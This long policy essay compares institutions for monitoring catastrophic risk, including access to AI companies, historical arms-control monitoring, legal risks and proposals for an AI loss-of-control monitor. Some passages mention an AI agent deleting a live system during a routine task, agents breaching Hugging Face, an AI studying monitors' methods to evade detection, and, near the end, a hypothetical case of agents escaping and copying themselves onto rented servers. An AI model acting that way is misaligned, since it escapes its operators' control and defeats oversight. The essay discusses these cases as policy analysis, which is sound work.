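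The European Commission enforced this right in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the research must concern systemic risks within the EU, such as threats to public health or elections. A monitor could use Article 40 to study how rumours of an outbreak spread in Italy, but hardly to find out whether an outbreak had begun in Indonesia. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The law was designed for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, so it is poorly suited to obtaining an AI developer's internal records.

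### Getting inside an AI company

Outsiders who want to test an AI model before its release need the company's permission. METR, the non-profit evaluator that refuses AI companies' money, had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes while working through a problem) and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication, a condition METR disclosed to readers.

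The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also relies on voluntary agreements. It can offer companies things that a small non-profit cannot, such as staff with security clearances and advice from weapons specialists. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published a joint report. The full terms of such agreements are not public, and a company that dislikes them can decline to renew.

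The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators more access and protection. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. After releasing a model, they must give a suitable number of evaluators free access for research. They may not retaliate against people who test in good faith, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

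The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power, which it could use from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent monitor cannot use this power unless the Commission appoints it as an expert.

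California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but it gives outsiders no right to enter a company. The developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A monitor will learn that incidents happened but may not be able to tell which companies had them.

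### Seismometers beside a Soviet test site

In 1986 a private American group obtained a monitoring station beside a Soviet nuclear test site, something no Western government had. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and was urging the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it thought a ban would be impossible to verify, according to the news report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

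Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to show that a nuclear test ban could be verified. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the agreement the group signed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May. Each side would accept three seismic stations around its main test site. The first year would cost NRDC an estimated $2.4 million.

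Berger, Brune and colleagues record in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that American university scientists set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The Soviet leadership's formal approval, *On building seismic stations* (1986), has the same date. In it, the leadership told the foreign ministry to inform the Americans that the government supported the scientists' agreement. The scientists had negotiated access that only the state could grant. NRDC planned to put more sensitive instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep to detect explosions equal to a few tons of TNT, when the treaty limit was 150,000 tons.

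Access on the American side was harder to arrange. When Soviet seismologists came to help choose locations for stations around the Nevada test site, the US government would let them visit only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device it preferred. The Soviet government had not accepted that offer, so the seismologists could not see the proposed locations. NRDC decided to build the Nevada stations anyway and send the data to a laboratory in San Diego.

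The project also bore on an American accusation that Soviet tests had exceeded the treaty limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its waves, but the same explosion produces a stronger signal in the hard rock of Kazakhstan than in Nevada. With *Y* as the size in kilotons, one standard pair of formulas is

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*
Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

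A signal of magnitude 6.1 from Kazakhstan therefore means about 160 kilotons, close to the limit, while the Nevada formula would give about 490. American officials made some allowance for the difference, but their critics thought it too small. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Амрамина and Пилипенко, argues that the project's results showed the accusation to be mistaken and got stalled talks moving. That may give the project too much credit, since seismologists had already made the same argument using data from distant stations.

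In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, and NRDC claimed that the project had helped to persuade important moderates. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate just before that October's summit in Iceland.

### How a host can shape the findings

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its officials required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The stations had been free to record while there were no tests, when the Soviet government wanted the world to know it wasn't testing. NRDC falsified nothing, and its work was still useful for calibrating other instruments, but a reader who relied on the stations alone would have learned only what the Soviet government allowed them to record.

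A host can also influence the wording of a conclusion. In early 2021 WHO sent experts to Wuhan to study the origin of Covid-19 with a team of Chinese scientists. The Chinese side did not hand over raw data on the 174 earliest known patients, and the two teams had to agree on a joint report, which called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The mission's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report did not recommend specific further studies of it.

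The same pressure could affect an AI evaluator, which needs the company's goodwill to test the next model. Staff might drop a harsh sentence unasked, or spend their three weeks on the tests least awkward for the company. There is no evidence that METR has done this. Still, a company can choose which evaluators to invite back, and over several years this favours those who cause it the least trouble.

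Capture of this kind is easier to prevent before the work starts. The evaluator can insist on a right to publish after a fixed period, with the company free to object only to the release of specific secrets. The evaluator should also report how much time it had, what it requested but did not receive, and who read the draft. Evidence that the host does not control also helps. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could record its larger nuclear tests after the stations near the site had stopped recording.

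### Norway's puzzle trial

Research using only public sources can still be a crime, as two researchers learned in Norway. In the late 1970s Norwegian prosecutors charged Ivar Johansen, a peace activist, and several others for mapping the country's military intelligence stations. Johansen had used telephone directories and trade union ballot results. His lawyers asked Nils Petter Gleditsch of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Owen Wilkes, a New Zealander who also worked there, to testify that this information was not secret.

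Gleditsch and Wilkes decided to prove the point by repeating the work more systematically. Gleditsch described their method to Waage in an interview in *A Social Democratic Peace*. They worked backwards through the telephone company's old directories until each "defence station" was no longer listed, which told them roughly when it had opened. They then visited the stations, photographed and sketched the antennas they could see from public places, and compared them with pictures in military handbooks. They used technical journals and hearings in the US Congress to help work out what the equipment did.

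Their report came out in 1979, just before Gleditsch testified. It described a network of listening posts that Norwegians operated and the United States paid for, and suggested that one of them intercepted the radio traffic of foreign embassies in Norway. Most Norwegians had known nothing about it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway nets its own spies* noted that the Norwegian government had itself financed the research.

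Prosecutors relied on the "puzzle" principle, under which harmless public facts can become a secret once somebody puts them together. Norwegian courts had previously applied it to Soviet spies, but prosecutors did not accuse Wilkes and Gleditsch of working for a foreign power. In NZPA's *Chch man pleads not guilty in Oslo*, Wilkes said the two had supposedly "created a new piece of information which should have been secret". The charges carried up to three years in prison. When the trial opened in May 1981, the court kept the indictment secret because it contained the same information as the report. The defence called this absurd, since anyone could already read the report.

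The puzzle principle has some merit, because intelligence analysis is meant to combine pieces of information into something new, and the result can help an enemy even if every piece was public. Gleditsch replied that the Russians had known about the stations for a long time, so the secret was being kept only from Norwegians. If a court accepts the principle without asking what an adversary already knows, better open-source analysis is more likely to break the law.

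The photographs weakened the defence because a 1914 law on military secrets prohibited taking them, so prosecutors could argue that one of the sources was illegal. Signs at the stations warned that the law applied, but Gleditsch admitted that he had never bothered to read it. The Oslo court gave Gleditsch and Wilkes suspended sentences of six months and ordered them to pay fines and costs. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, and two of its five judges wanted to send them to prison. A court in Sweden separately sentenced Wilkes to six months for gathering information on defence installations there.

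Supporters paid the Norwegian fines, but the researchers lost support at work. Most of PRIO's senior researchers criticised the report, and some suggested that Gleditsch take unpaid leave. A new Conservative government appointed a committee to review Norwegian research on peace and international relations. Gleditsch feared that the institute would close, but it kept its public funding. He later thought that colleagues who saw a draft might have sensibly advised him to cut some detail, which is a good argument for internal review even when every fact is public.

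Norway has since become more protective of this kind of work. *Surveillance Under Control?* (Gleditsch, 2015) describes a 1996 reform that gave a parliamentary committee oversight of all the secret services and included critics of government security policy among its members. Gleditsch still could not see his police file for 1977 to 1982. *Norwegian Supreme Court* (Schjødt, 2015) reports that in 2015 the court cancelled the security police's seizure of a documentary maker's footage because the footage might expose his sources. That ruling would protect a monitor's informants, but it did not abolish the puzzle principle.

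### Legal risks today

In the United States, the legal risk comes mainly from secret documents. *Morison Convicted of Spying, Stealing Navy Documents* (Lardner, 1985) reported the first conviction under the espionage statute for leaking to the press, that of Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who had given three secret satellite photographs to a British magazine. For decades prosecutors pursued leakers but not publishers, but in 2024 Julian Assange of WikiLeaks pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence secrets. A monitor that uses only open sources faces much less legal risk than one that accepts leaks.

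Britain's National Security Act of 2023 makes it a crime to obtain or disclose protected information for a foreign power in a way that harms the country's safety or interests. Financial help from a foreign government can establish the link to a foreign power, so a monitor that takes foreign grants should get legal advice before it studies British defences.

Russian law is far more dangerous. The naval journalist Grigory Pasko reported on the dumping of radioactive waste at sea. A court acquitted him of treason in 1999, but a retrial ended in a four-year sentence, which a higher court confirmed, according to Bellona (2002), the website of a Norwegian environmental group. Igor Sutyagin, an arms control researcher in Moscow, had no security clearance and wrote his reports from open sources. Bellona found that prosecutors had based their case against him on a secret decree, so he could not have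 known what it prohibited. A court sentenced him to 15 years in 2004, and he left Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2010.

Russia can ban an organisation by declaring it "undesirable", as it did to Bellingcat in 2022 and to Bellona in 2023. Russians who take part in its work or send it money then risk prosecution. China widened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", without defining those interests. That March, police had raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and soon afterwards a major Chinese academic database cut off many foreign subscribers.

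Democratic governments sometimes use milder penalties against researchers. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including the heads of groups that study online hate and disinformation, and accused them of promoting censorship.

In some democracies, defamation suits are a greater everyday risk than prosecution. In 2021 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group, sued Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, in London for linking him to Wagner. The case collapsed in 2022 after Prigozhin's lawyers withdrew, and Prigozhin later admitted founding the group. Higgins was left with about £70,000 (roughly $90,000) in costs, nearly a third of Sentinel's annual budget. American law protects monitors better, because a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An AI company could still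 force a small evaluator to spend its money on lawyers by suing it.

These risks make coverage uneven. Suppose two countries each have 100 dangerous laboratory accidents, and outsiders can discover 40% of them in the open country but only 5% in the closed one. A monitor will count 40 in one and 5 in the other, and the open country will look eight times as dangerous. Its citizens may reasonably object that openness has damaged their reputation. The monitor should publish an estimate, even a rough one, of how much it can detect in each country beside any comparison. It should also let researchers in dangerous places work anonymously, although this makes their errors harder to trace.

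### Rights, agreements and clearances

A monitor can gain access to closed information through a legal right, an agreement with the holder or a security clearance, and in each case a different party can end that access.

| Route | Who can end the access | Who controls publication | Use across rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right | A legislature or court | Usually the monitor | Limited to countries with such a law |
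| Agreement | The holder of the data | Whoever the contract names | Possible if each host sees a benefit |
| Security clearance | The government that issued it | That government | Very difficult |

Before their trial, Gleditsch and Wilkes used the US Freedom of Information Act, which is open to foreigners, to investigate Loran-C, a radio navigation system with stations in Norway. An official Norwegian inquiry had removed a reference to strategic submarines from its public summary. In the first batch of documents the two men received, American officials had blanked out everything about the matter except a heading, "Subject: Polaris Program", the name of the American missile submarines. Further requests produced confirmation that the American ambassador had told Norway's foreign minister about the connection between Loran-C and Polaris in 1958. But the act does not apply to private companies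 or properly classified documents, and answers can take years.

Agreements can give monitors access where no such law exists, as NRDC found in Kazakhstan. They work best when the monitor has something the host wants, such as credibility with the other side, and tend to fail when the host no longer wants outsiders to look. A monitor should therefore report a sudden loss of access as information, without assuming it proves guilt.

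Security clearances give analysts access to the most secret material but have the most serious drawbacks. An analyst with a clearance often cannot tell readers why a forecast has changed and must submit publications for official review. Rival governments would also have good reason to treat the analyst's whole organisation as part of a foreign intelligence service, which would endanger its local sources. An article in The Cipher Brief suggested several ways for governments to work with outside analysts, including online spaces where trusted outsiders share leads, selective declassification, and legal protection for companies that give governments sensitive data. Some of these would help a monitor, especially declassification, which would let everyone see the same evidence. But the article describes such analysts as "intelligence auxiliaries" who should serve national priorities.

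For AI, an independent monitor would do best to seek a legal right to test models and inspect safety records, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. The AI Act's power to appoint outside experts comes closest to this, but its value depends on whether the Commission chooses experts who might embarrass a company and lets them publish. In countries without such a law, the monitor would still need each company's consent, which a Chinese developer is unlikely to give if the monitor's staff hold American security clearances.

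## Institutional models and proposals compared

A monitor will look American to a Chinese company if its analysts hold American security clearances. The people who run a monitor can also make it seem tied to one country. Their influence depends on who appoints and can remove its leaders, who sets its questions, who approves its text and how fast it reports.

Five existing bodies that assess global dangers differ widely on these points. The IPCC, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report all review published research. The IAEA checks what states do with nuclear material, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes figures on weapons and military spending.

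| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who sets its questions | Who approves its text | How fast it reports | Who can remove its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Member governments elect them | Governments, advised by scientists | Governments, line by line for summaries | Every five to seven years | Governments can decline to re-elect them |
| UN AI panel | The General Assembly appoints members, who elect co-chairs | The panel, within the Assembly's mandate | The panel | Yearly, with briefs in between | The founding resolution gives no procedure |
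| International AI Safety Report | The British government chose the chair | The chair and writers, within an agreed scope | The chair | Yearly, with short updates | The British government, as sponsor |
| IAEA | A board of 35 states, with all members' approval | Agreements with each inspected state | The Director General | Quarterly in the most disputed cases | The board can decline to reappoint |
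| SIPRI | A board that the Swedish government appoints | The board, the director and project funders | SIPRI | Yearly for its main figures | The board |

### Governments as editors

Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, and governments then negotiate the summaries that ministers read. Representatives of 195 member states approve each summary line by line (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). A government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later, which makes the findings easier to use in treaties and national policy.

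This process is slow and can remove useful material. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments meeting in Berlin in April 2014 cut nearly three-quarters of the summary of his subject before they would accept it. The full chapter survived, but the summary is the part that most politicians read. Pouget and colleagues note a related accusation, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

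Governments can also influence the IPCC through its elections. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, replaced. The Bush administration did not support him for a second term, and in April 2002 governments elected Rajendra Pachauri instead. Pachauri had strong support among developing countries and might have won anyway. But a chair who hopes for re-election has a reason to avoid offending large governments.

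### The UN's panel on AI

Governments have a say over who sits on the UN's AI panel but not over the text of its reports. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established the panel, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends all 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

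Governments disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to supervise the panel lightly and have more influence over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies out, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

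In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because one member was Russian. The vote shows broad acceptance of the panel, but it covered only the panel's membership, and governments have not had to agree to any of its findings, as they would at the IPCC.

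The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July. It wrote the report in about three months, over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's abilities. It also describes an "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers may not have clear evidence of a danger until it is too late to act on it.

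The most detailed criticism came within days, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it protected its independence. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Members must disclose conflicts of interest to the UN, but the panel's report contained no individual declarations, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report described a broad consensus without showing where members disagreed, and that it relied on AI developers' own evidence while warning readers about such evidence. They stressed that none of this proved capture.

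In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Published declarations of interest would help readers judge how much such ties mattered, though the ties alone would not prove that anyone had changed a finding.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, which could make them harder to hold responsible. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, called the panel redundant because two UN agencies already covered the same issues.

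Two limits in the founding resolution matter more for early warning. The panel may assess only existing research, so it cannot investigate an incident that nobody has written about. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it could not examine, for example, a proposal to use AI to help decide whether a nuclear attack is under way.

Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but they can close the panel. The Assembly may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews it at the 2027–28 session, soon after the next annual report, due in May 2027.

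### A chair with the last word

The International AI Safety Report gives governments less control than the IPCC does. According to Pouget and colleagues, the British government set the report's procedures and gave full editorial control to the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record their dissent. In the 2024 interim report, Ireland's representative recorded an objection that the general tone was "excessively negative". The report published both the original text and the objection, whereas a similar objection at the IPCC could have led to days of bargaining over the wording.

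This arrangement is also fast. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. But only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part in the first round, and the result depends heavily on the judgement of one person, Bengio. He also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies would not represent two fully independent opinions.

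Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce a slow, broad one with governments deeply involved, and a separate body would produce a fast one led by scientists. They warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN might weaken the treatment of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN created a panel close to the kind they had warned against. The vote of 117 to 2 suggests that they underestimated how much acceptance such a panel could win, though it did not win over the country with the most advanced AI companies.

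### Inspectors and a state-funded institute

The IAEA combines open sources with a legal right to follow them up. After failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, it began to compare states' declarations with scientific papers, news reports and commercial satellite images. In 2004 its analysts noticed that current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority had published work on nuclear experiments that Egypt had never reported. Inspectors asked Egypt about the experiments, and it acknowledged the omissions. An independent monitor could have found the same papers, but Egypt would have had no duty to answer its questions.

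The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency signs its reports, and member states do not edit them, but they can try to remove the Director General. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had contradicted its claims about Iraq, but it found no support on the board and gave up. An earlier American campaign, against José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, had succeeded. Member states dismissed him in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

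SIPRI shows that a state can fund an institute and appoint its board without controlling what it publishes. Sweden's parliament founded it in 1966, and the Swedish government provides much of its money. SIPRI publishes figures on Sweden's arms exports, and its permanent directors have all been foreigners. The current director, Karim Haggag, is a former Egyptian diplomat. But SIPRI's freedom rests partly on custom, and the Swedish government has had little reason to object to its work. Nobody knows how much of that freedom SIPRI would keep if it accused a close ally of Sweden of hiding a weapons programme.

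SIPRI also depends on other monitors. Analysts from the Federation of American Scientists help write its estimates of nuclear arsenals, so agreement between the two organisations' figures does little to confirm them.

### Why the UN has no analysis unit of its own

UN members have repeatedly resisted giving the organisation a general capacity to analyse threats. In March 1987 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar opened the Office for Research and the Collection of Information, which was meant to warn him of approaching conflicts. Some conservative American senators feared that Soviet staff would use it for espionage. The office was small and spent much of its time summarising the news and drafting speeches. Pérez de Cuéllar's successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, closed it in 1992 and moved its work into a new political department.

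In 1994, the UN failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda, although its commander there had warned headquarters that January of a plan to kill Tutsis. An independent inquiry in 1999 criticised the UN's weak capacity for analysis and its members' lack of will to act. Better analysis might not have been enough, since governments that did not want to send troops could have ignored it.

In August 2000 a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi proposed a new Information and Strategic Analysis Secretariat. It would have combined several small units and added specialists such as military analysts and experts on organised crime. Without it, the panel wrote, the UN's staff would remain "a reactive institution, unable to get ahead of daily events". Many developing countries saw the proposed body as an intelligence service under another name. They feared that powerful states would supply most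 of its information and use its findings to justify intervening in weaker ones. Member states did not approve it, or the smaller unit that Secretary-General Kofi Annan later requested.

Americans objected in 1987 because they worried about what their rival would learn. The objections in 2000 came from weaker states, which were worried about what the Americans and their allies would do. An intergovernmental monitor of catastrophic risk would probably face both objections, since it would have to study secret weapons programmes as well as weak health systems.

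UN member states have accepted analysis with a narrow purpose. From the mid-2000s, UN peacekeeping missions set up joint analysis centres, and in 2017 the UN adopted an intelligence policy for peacekeeping that forbids clandestine methods. These centres help protect soldiers, many of them from developing countries, and work only where a mission already has a mandate. Governments have also accepted disease surveillance at WHO and nuclear safeguards at the IAEA. An intergovernmental body is therefore more likely to get permission to study one agreed danger than to choose its own questions about its members.

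### Three proposals

In *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, Bressler and Alstott (2023) proposed a panel that would cover all global catastrophic risks and study how they interact. Each participating country would send one delegate to an assembly, which would elect the panel's leaders. Expert boards would propose topics and choose authors, who would review published research and set out uncertainties and disagreements instead of seeking consensus. Unlike the IPCC, the panel would recommend policies.

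Bressler and Alstott propose replacing unanimity with a 90% threshold to make it harder for governments to block the work. If 195 delegates voted, 20 could defeat a proposal. One hostile government could not do so alone, but NATO's 32 members could easily block a report on nuclear weapons. Delegates who miss the one-month deadline for voting on a topic do not count, so a lower turnout would make blocking easier. If only 60 voted, seven could defeat a proposal.

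The panel would also be slow, taking at least a year and a half to produce a report. After the month for approving a topic, the authors would have about a year to write a draft. Expert review would take several months and government review another two. Delegates would then vote on the report and on each line of its summary for policymakers.

Other reformers want to remove secrecy but keep the work inside one state. In The Cipher Brief's *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances*, an American intelligence officer with 20 years' experience of open sources argues that organisations built to protect secrets treat public information as an afterthought and restrict access to the results. The officer proposes a new agency outside the intelligence community that would hire people after ordinary background checks and deliver its work to officials' phones. By law,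 only a handful of liaison staff could hold security clearances.

In *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security*, Gauthier (2025) proposes an agency that would start with 25 civilian staff and $25 million, taken from existing programmes. Gauthier would begin with a task force in the Executive Office of the President and give the agency a seat on the National Security Council.

Such an agency could share its work with allies and employ people who cannot or will not get a security clearance, but it would still serve American priorities. The officer in The Cipher Brief wants it to have a department for public "shame and blame" campaigns against adversaries, which would make foreign readers suspicious of everything else it published. Openness would not protect it from politics. The Director of National Intelligence closed the group that wrote Global Trends, a public report.

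The third proposal, from Bollinger and colleagues, is an international monitor for loss of control over AI. They would limit it to monitoring and leave regulation and emergency response to other bodies, because they think an organisation that tried to combine warning with response would do neither well. The monitor would look for small failures as well as disasters. For example, in December 2025 an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, but a monitor could still learn from the case.

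The monitor would be federated, meaning that many contributors would work under shared standards. These could include governments, universities, campaign groups and individuals. One person might track companies' AI chip purchases through public filings while another watched developers' forums for reports of strange behaviour. State AI safety institutes would use their voluntary agreements with the companies to get access to confidential data.

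Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. The monitor would have no legal right to the most revealing records, and they think companies are unlikely to share them voluntarily. The institutes acting as its intermediaries might become too close to the companies. Spies would want the information it gathered, and an AI system trying to escape detection could study its published methods. Bollinger and colleagues would therefore publish the general approach but share the detailed warning signs only with trusted specialists, which would make part of the work harder for outsiders to check. Governments might also lose interest if no disaster happened.

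| Proposal | Who appoints its leaders | Who sets its questions | Who approves its text | How fast it reports | Who can remove its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel on global catastrophic risks | An assembly with one delegate per country | Expert boards, if 90% of voting delegates agree | 90% of delegates | At least 18 months per report | Delegates, at the next election |
| American open-source agency | The president | The executive branch, with requests from intelligence agencies | The agency | Around the clock | The president |
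| Federated AI monitor | Left open | The monitor, within loss of control over AI | Left open | Continuously | Left open |

The three gaps in the last row are serious. A network of volunteers and institutes can collect reports without a director, but somebody has to decide when the evidence justifies a public warning and answer for that decision. If the founders do not settle who appoints and dismisses that person, the largest donor or the most helpful state institute may end up with that power.

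### Where to let governments in

Having governments approve a text brings acceptance, but it takes time and gives each government a chance to remove whatever embarrasses it. A monitor can reduce these problems by involving governments where delay does less harm, such as in choosing leaders or agreeing on rules in advance.

Asteroid warnings don't need government approval because the threshold for issuing them is set in advance. After a meteor injured more than 1,000 people in Russia in 2013, the UN General Assembly welcomed plans for an international network of observatories. The network issues a warning when an asteroid larger than about ten metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. On 29 January 2025 it issued one for 2024 YR4, an asteroid discovered a month earlier. The estimated chance of impact rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero by the end of February. Asteroids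 are an easy case, since nobody is to blame for them and astronomers everywhere can check the orbit. But governments could similarly agree that a monitor should alert them whenever, for example, it puts the chance of a new pandemic above 5%.

Governments can also comment on a report without having a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council review the UN panel's annual report and add footnotes. Readers could then see where a government objects, which they could not if the disputed text were deleted. The paper also suggested that working groups release urgent reports as drafts and consult more widely before the final versions.

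A mixed board would spread the power to appoint and dismiss the director. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has a 28-member board that includes donor and recipient governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers, campaigners and independent members. A monitor could use a similar mix but should leave out the companies it watches. If five of its 15 board members came from governments and dismissing the director took ten votes, the governments would have to persuade five other members. A single fixed term would also mean the director didn't have to please anyone to be re-elected. The board should have no power over individual findings, or its members could negotiate over them as governments do at the IPCC's approval meeting.

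Regional seats help only if their holders are free to disagree with their governments. The UN panel has members from every region, yet Ukraine objected to a Russian expert serving in a personal capacity. National science academies could nominate candidates instead of ministries, although some academies also answer to the state. Regional seats are still worth having because analysts from different places notice different things, and a finding about an African outbreak will be easier to accept if Africans helped make it.

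A charter cannot guarantee that people will respect these arrangements. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. A monitor's board would have the same difficulty dismissing a director who personally controlled the monitor's relations with donors or data suppliers.

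No host country is certain to stay neutral. Sweden was outside all military alliances when it founded SIPRI, but it joined NATO in 2024. Russia stopped regarding Switzerland as neutral after the Swiss adopted EU sanctions over Ukraine in 2022. A host can also control who attends meetings. The United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, so the UN General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. A monitor could depend less on any one host by keeping offices and copies of its records in two or three countries that are not allied with each other.

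The host country's law matters at least as much as its foreign policy. Since 2009 Switzerland has given Gavi legal immunities like those of treaty organisations. Similar immunities would protect a monitor from hostile lawsuits, but also from legitimate ones. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. In 2016 an American appeals court rejected the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. A monitor that accepts immunity should therefore agree in advance to independent arbitration for anyone its mistakes harm.

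Outside audits have a better record than most of these devices. After the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers, the UN and the IPCC asked a council of national science academies to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council's August 2010 report led to an executive committee and a conflict-of-interest policy. This audit happened only after a public scandal, so a monitor should schedule audits from the start and let someone other than its director choose the auditor.

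None of these devices can make a government accept a finding it has strong reasons to reject. They are more useful with other audiences, especially governments that have no direct stake and want to know whether the monitor works for a rival.

### An AI escape under three models

The three models would differ most in an emergency. In a hypothetical case, AI agents being tested at an American company escape on a Monday, rent servers in three countries and begin copying themselves. The company discovers this on Tuesday and says nothing publicly while its engineers try to stop them.

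The federated monitor would probably notice first. On Tuesday a volunteer sees complaints about odd server orders on a developers' forum, and an analyst finds a matching burst of new web addresses in public records. Criminals using ordinary software could leave the same traces, and only the server companies' logs would show who or what was responsible. The monitor asks a state AI institute to request the logs, but the institute cannot compel the companies to provide them. By Wednesday evening the monitor might estimate a 30% chance that AI agents are operating without human control.

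At 30%, the warning would be more likely to be wrong than right. If server companies reacted by cutting off thousands of customers, they might needlessly take hospitals' computers offline. Open contribution would also let a rival company plant false reports. The monitor, which could not order anyone to switch off a server, should therefore warn the server companies and several governments privately on Wednesday and publish soon afterwards, without naming the suspected company.

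The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would have almost nothing to assess on Wednesday because no research would exist yet. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the panel took between seven and twelve weeks to publish a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which was released on 21 September as an advance unedited version. The brief concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and it distinguished what had happened from what more capable agents might do later. Two months is quick for 40 experts spread around the world. A brief produced at that speed would come too late to help contain the agents, but in time to inform governments considering new rules.

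Under Bressler and Alstott's proposal, delegates would have a month to decide whether to begin a report, and 20 of them could block it. A finished report would arrive at least 18 months after a loss of control. By then its main value would be political, because a government that had endorsed its account of events could not easily deny them. The panel would be more useful in the immediate response if it had already reported on the danger and persuaded governments to agree on what counts as loss of control and whom to call in each country.

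These bodies could therefore work in sequence, as long as the monitor kept its evidence for the UN panel to examine and the panel was willing to say when the monitor had been wrong. But on Wednesday everyone would most want to know whether the agents were still running, and none of the three bodies could make the company tell them. If lives were at risk, a state office might get that information under California's 24-hour reporting rule, but it would have no duty to share it with them.
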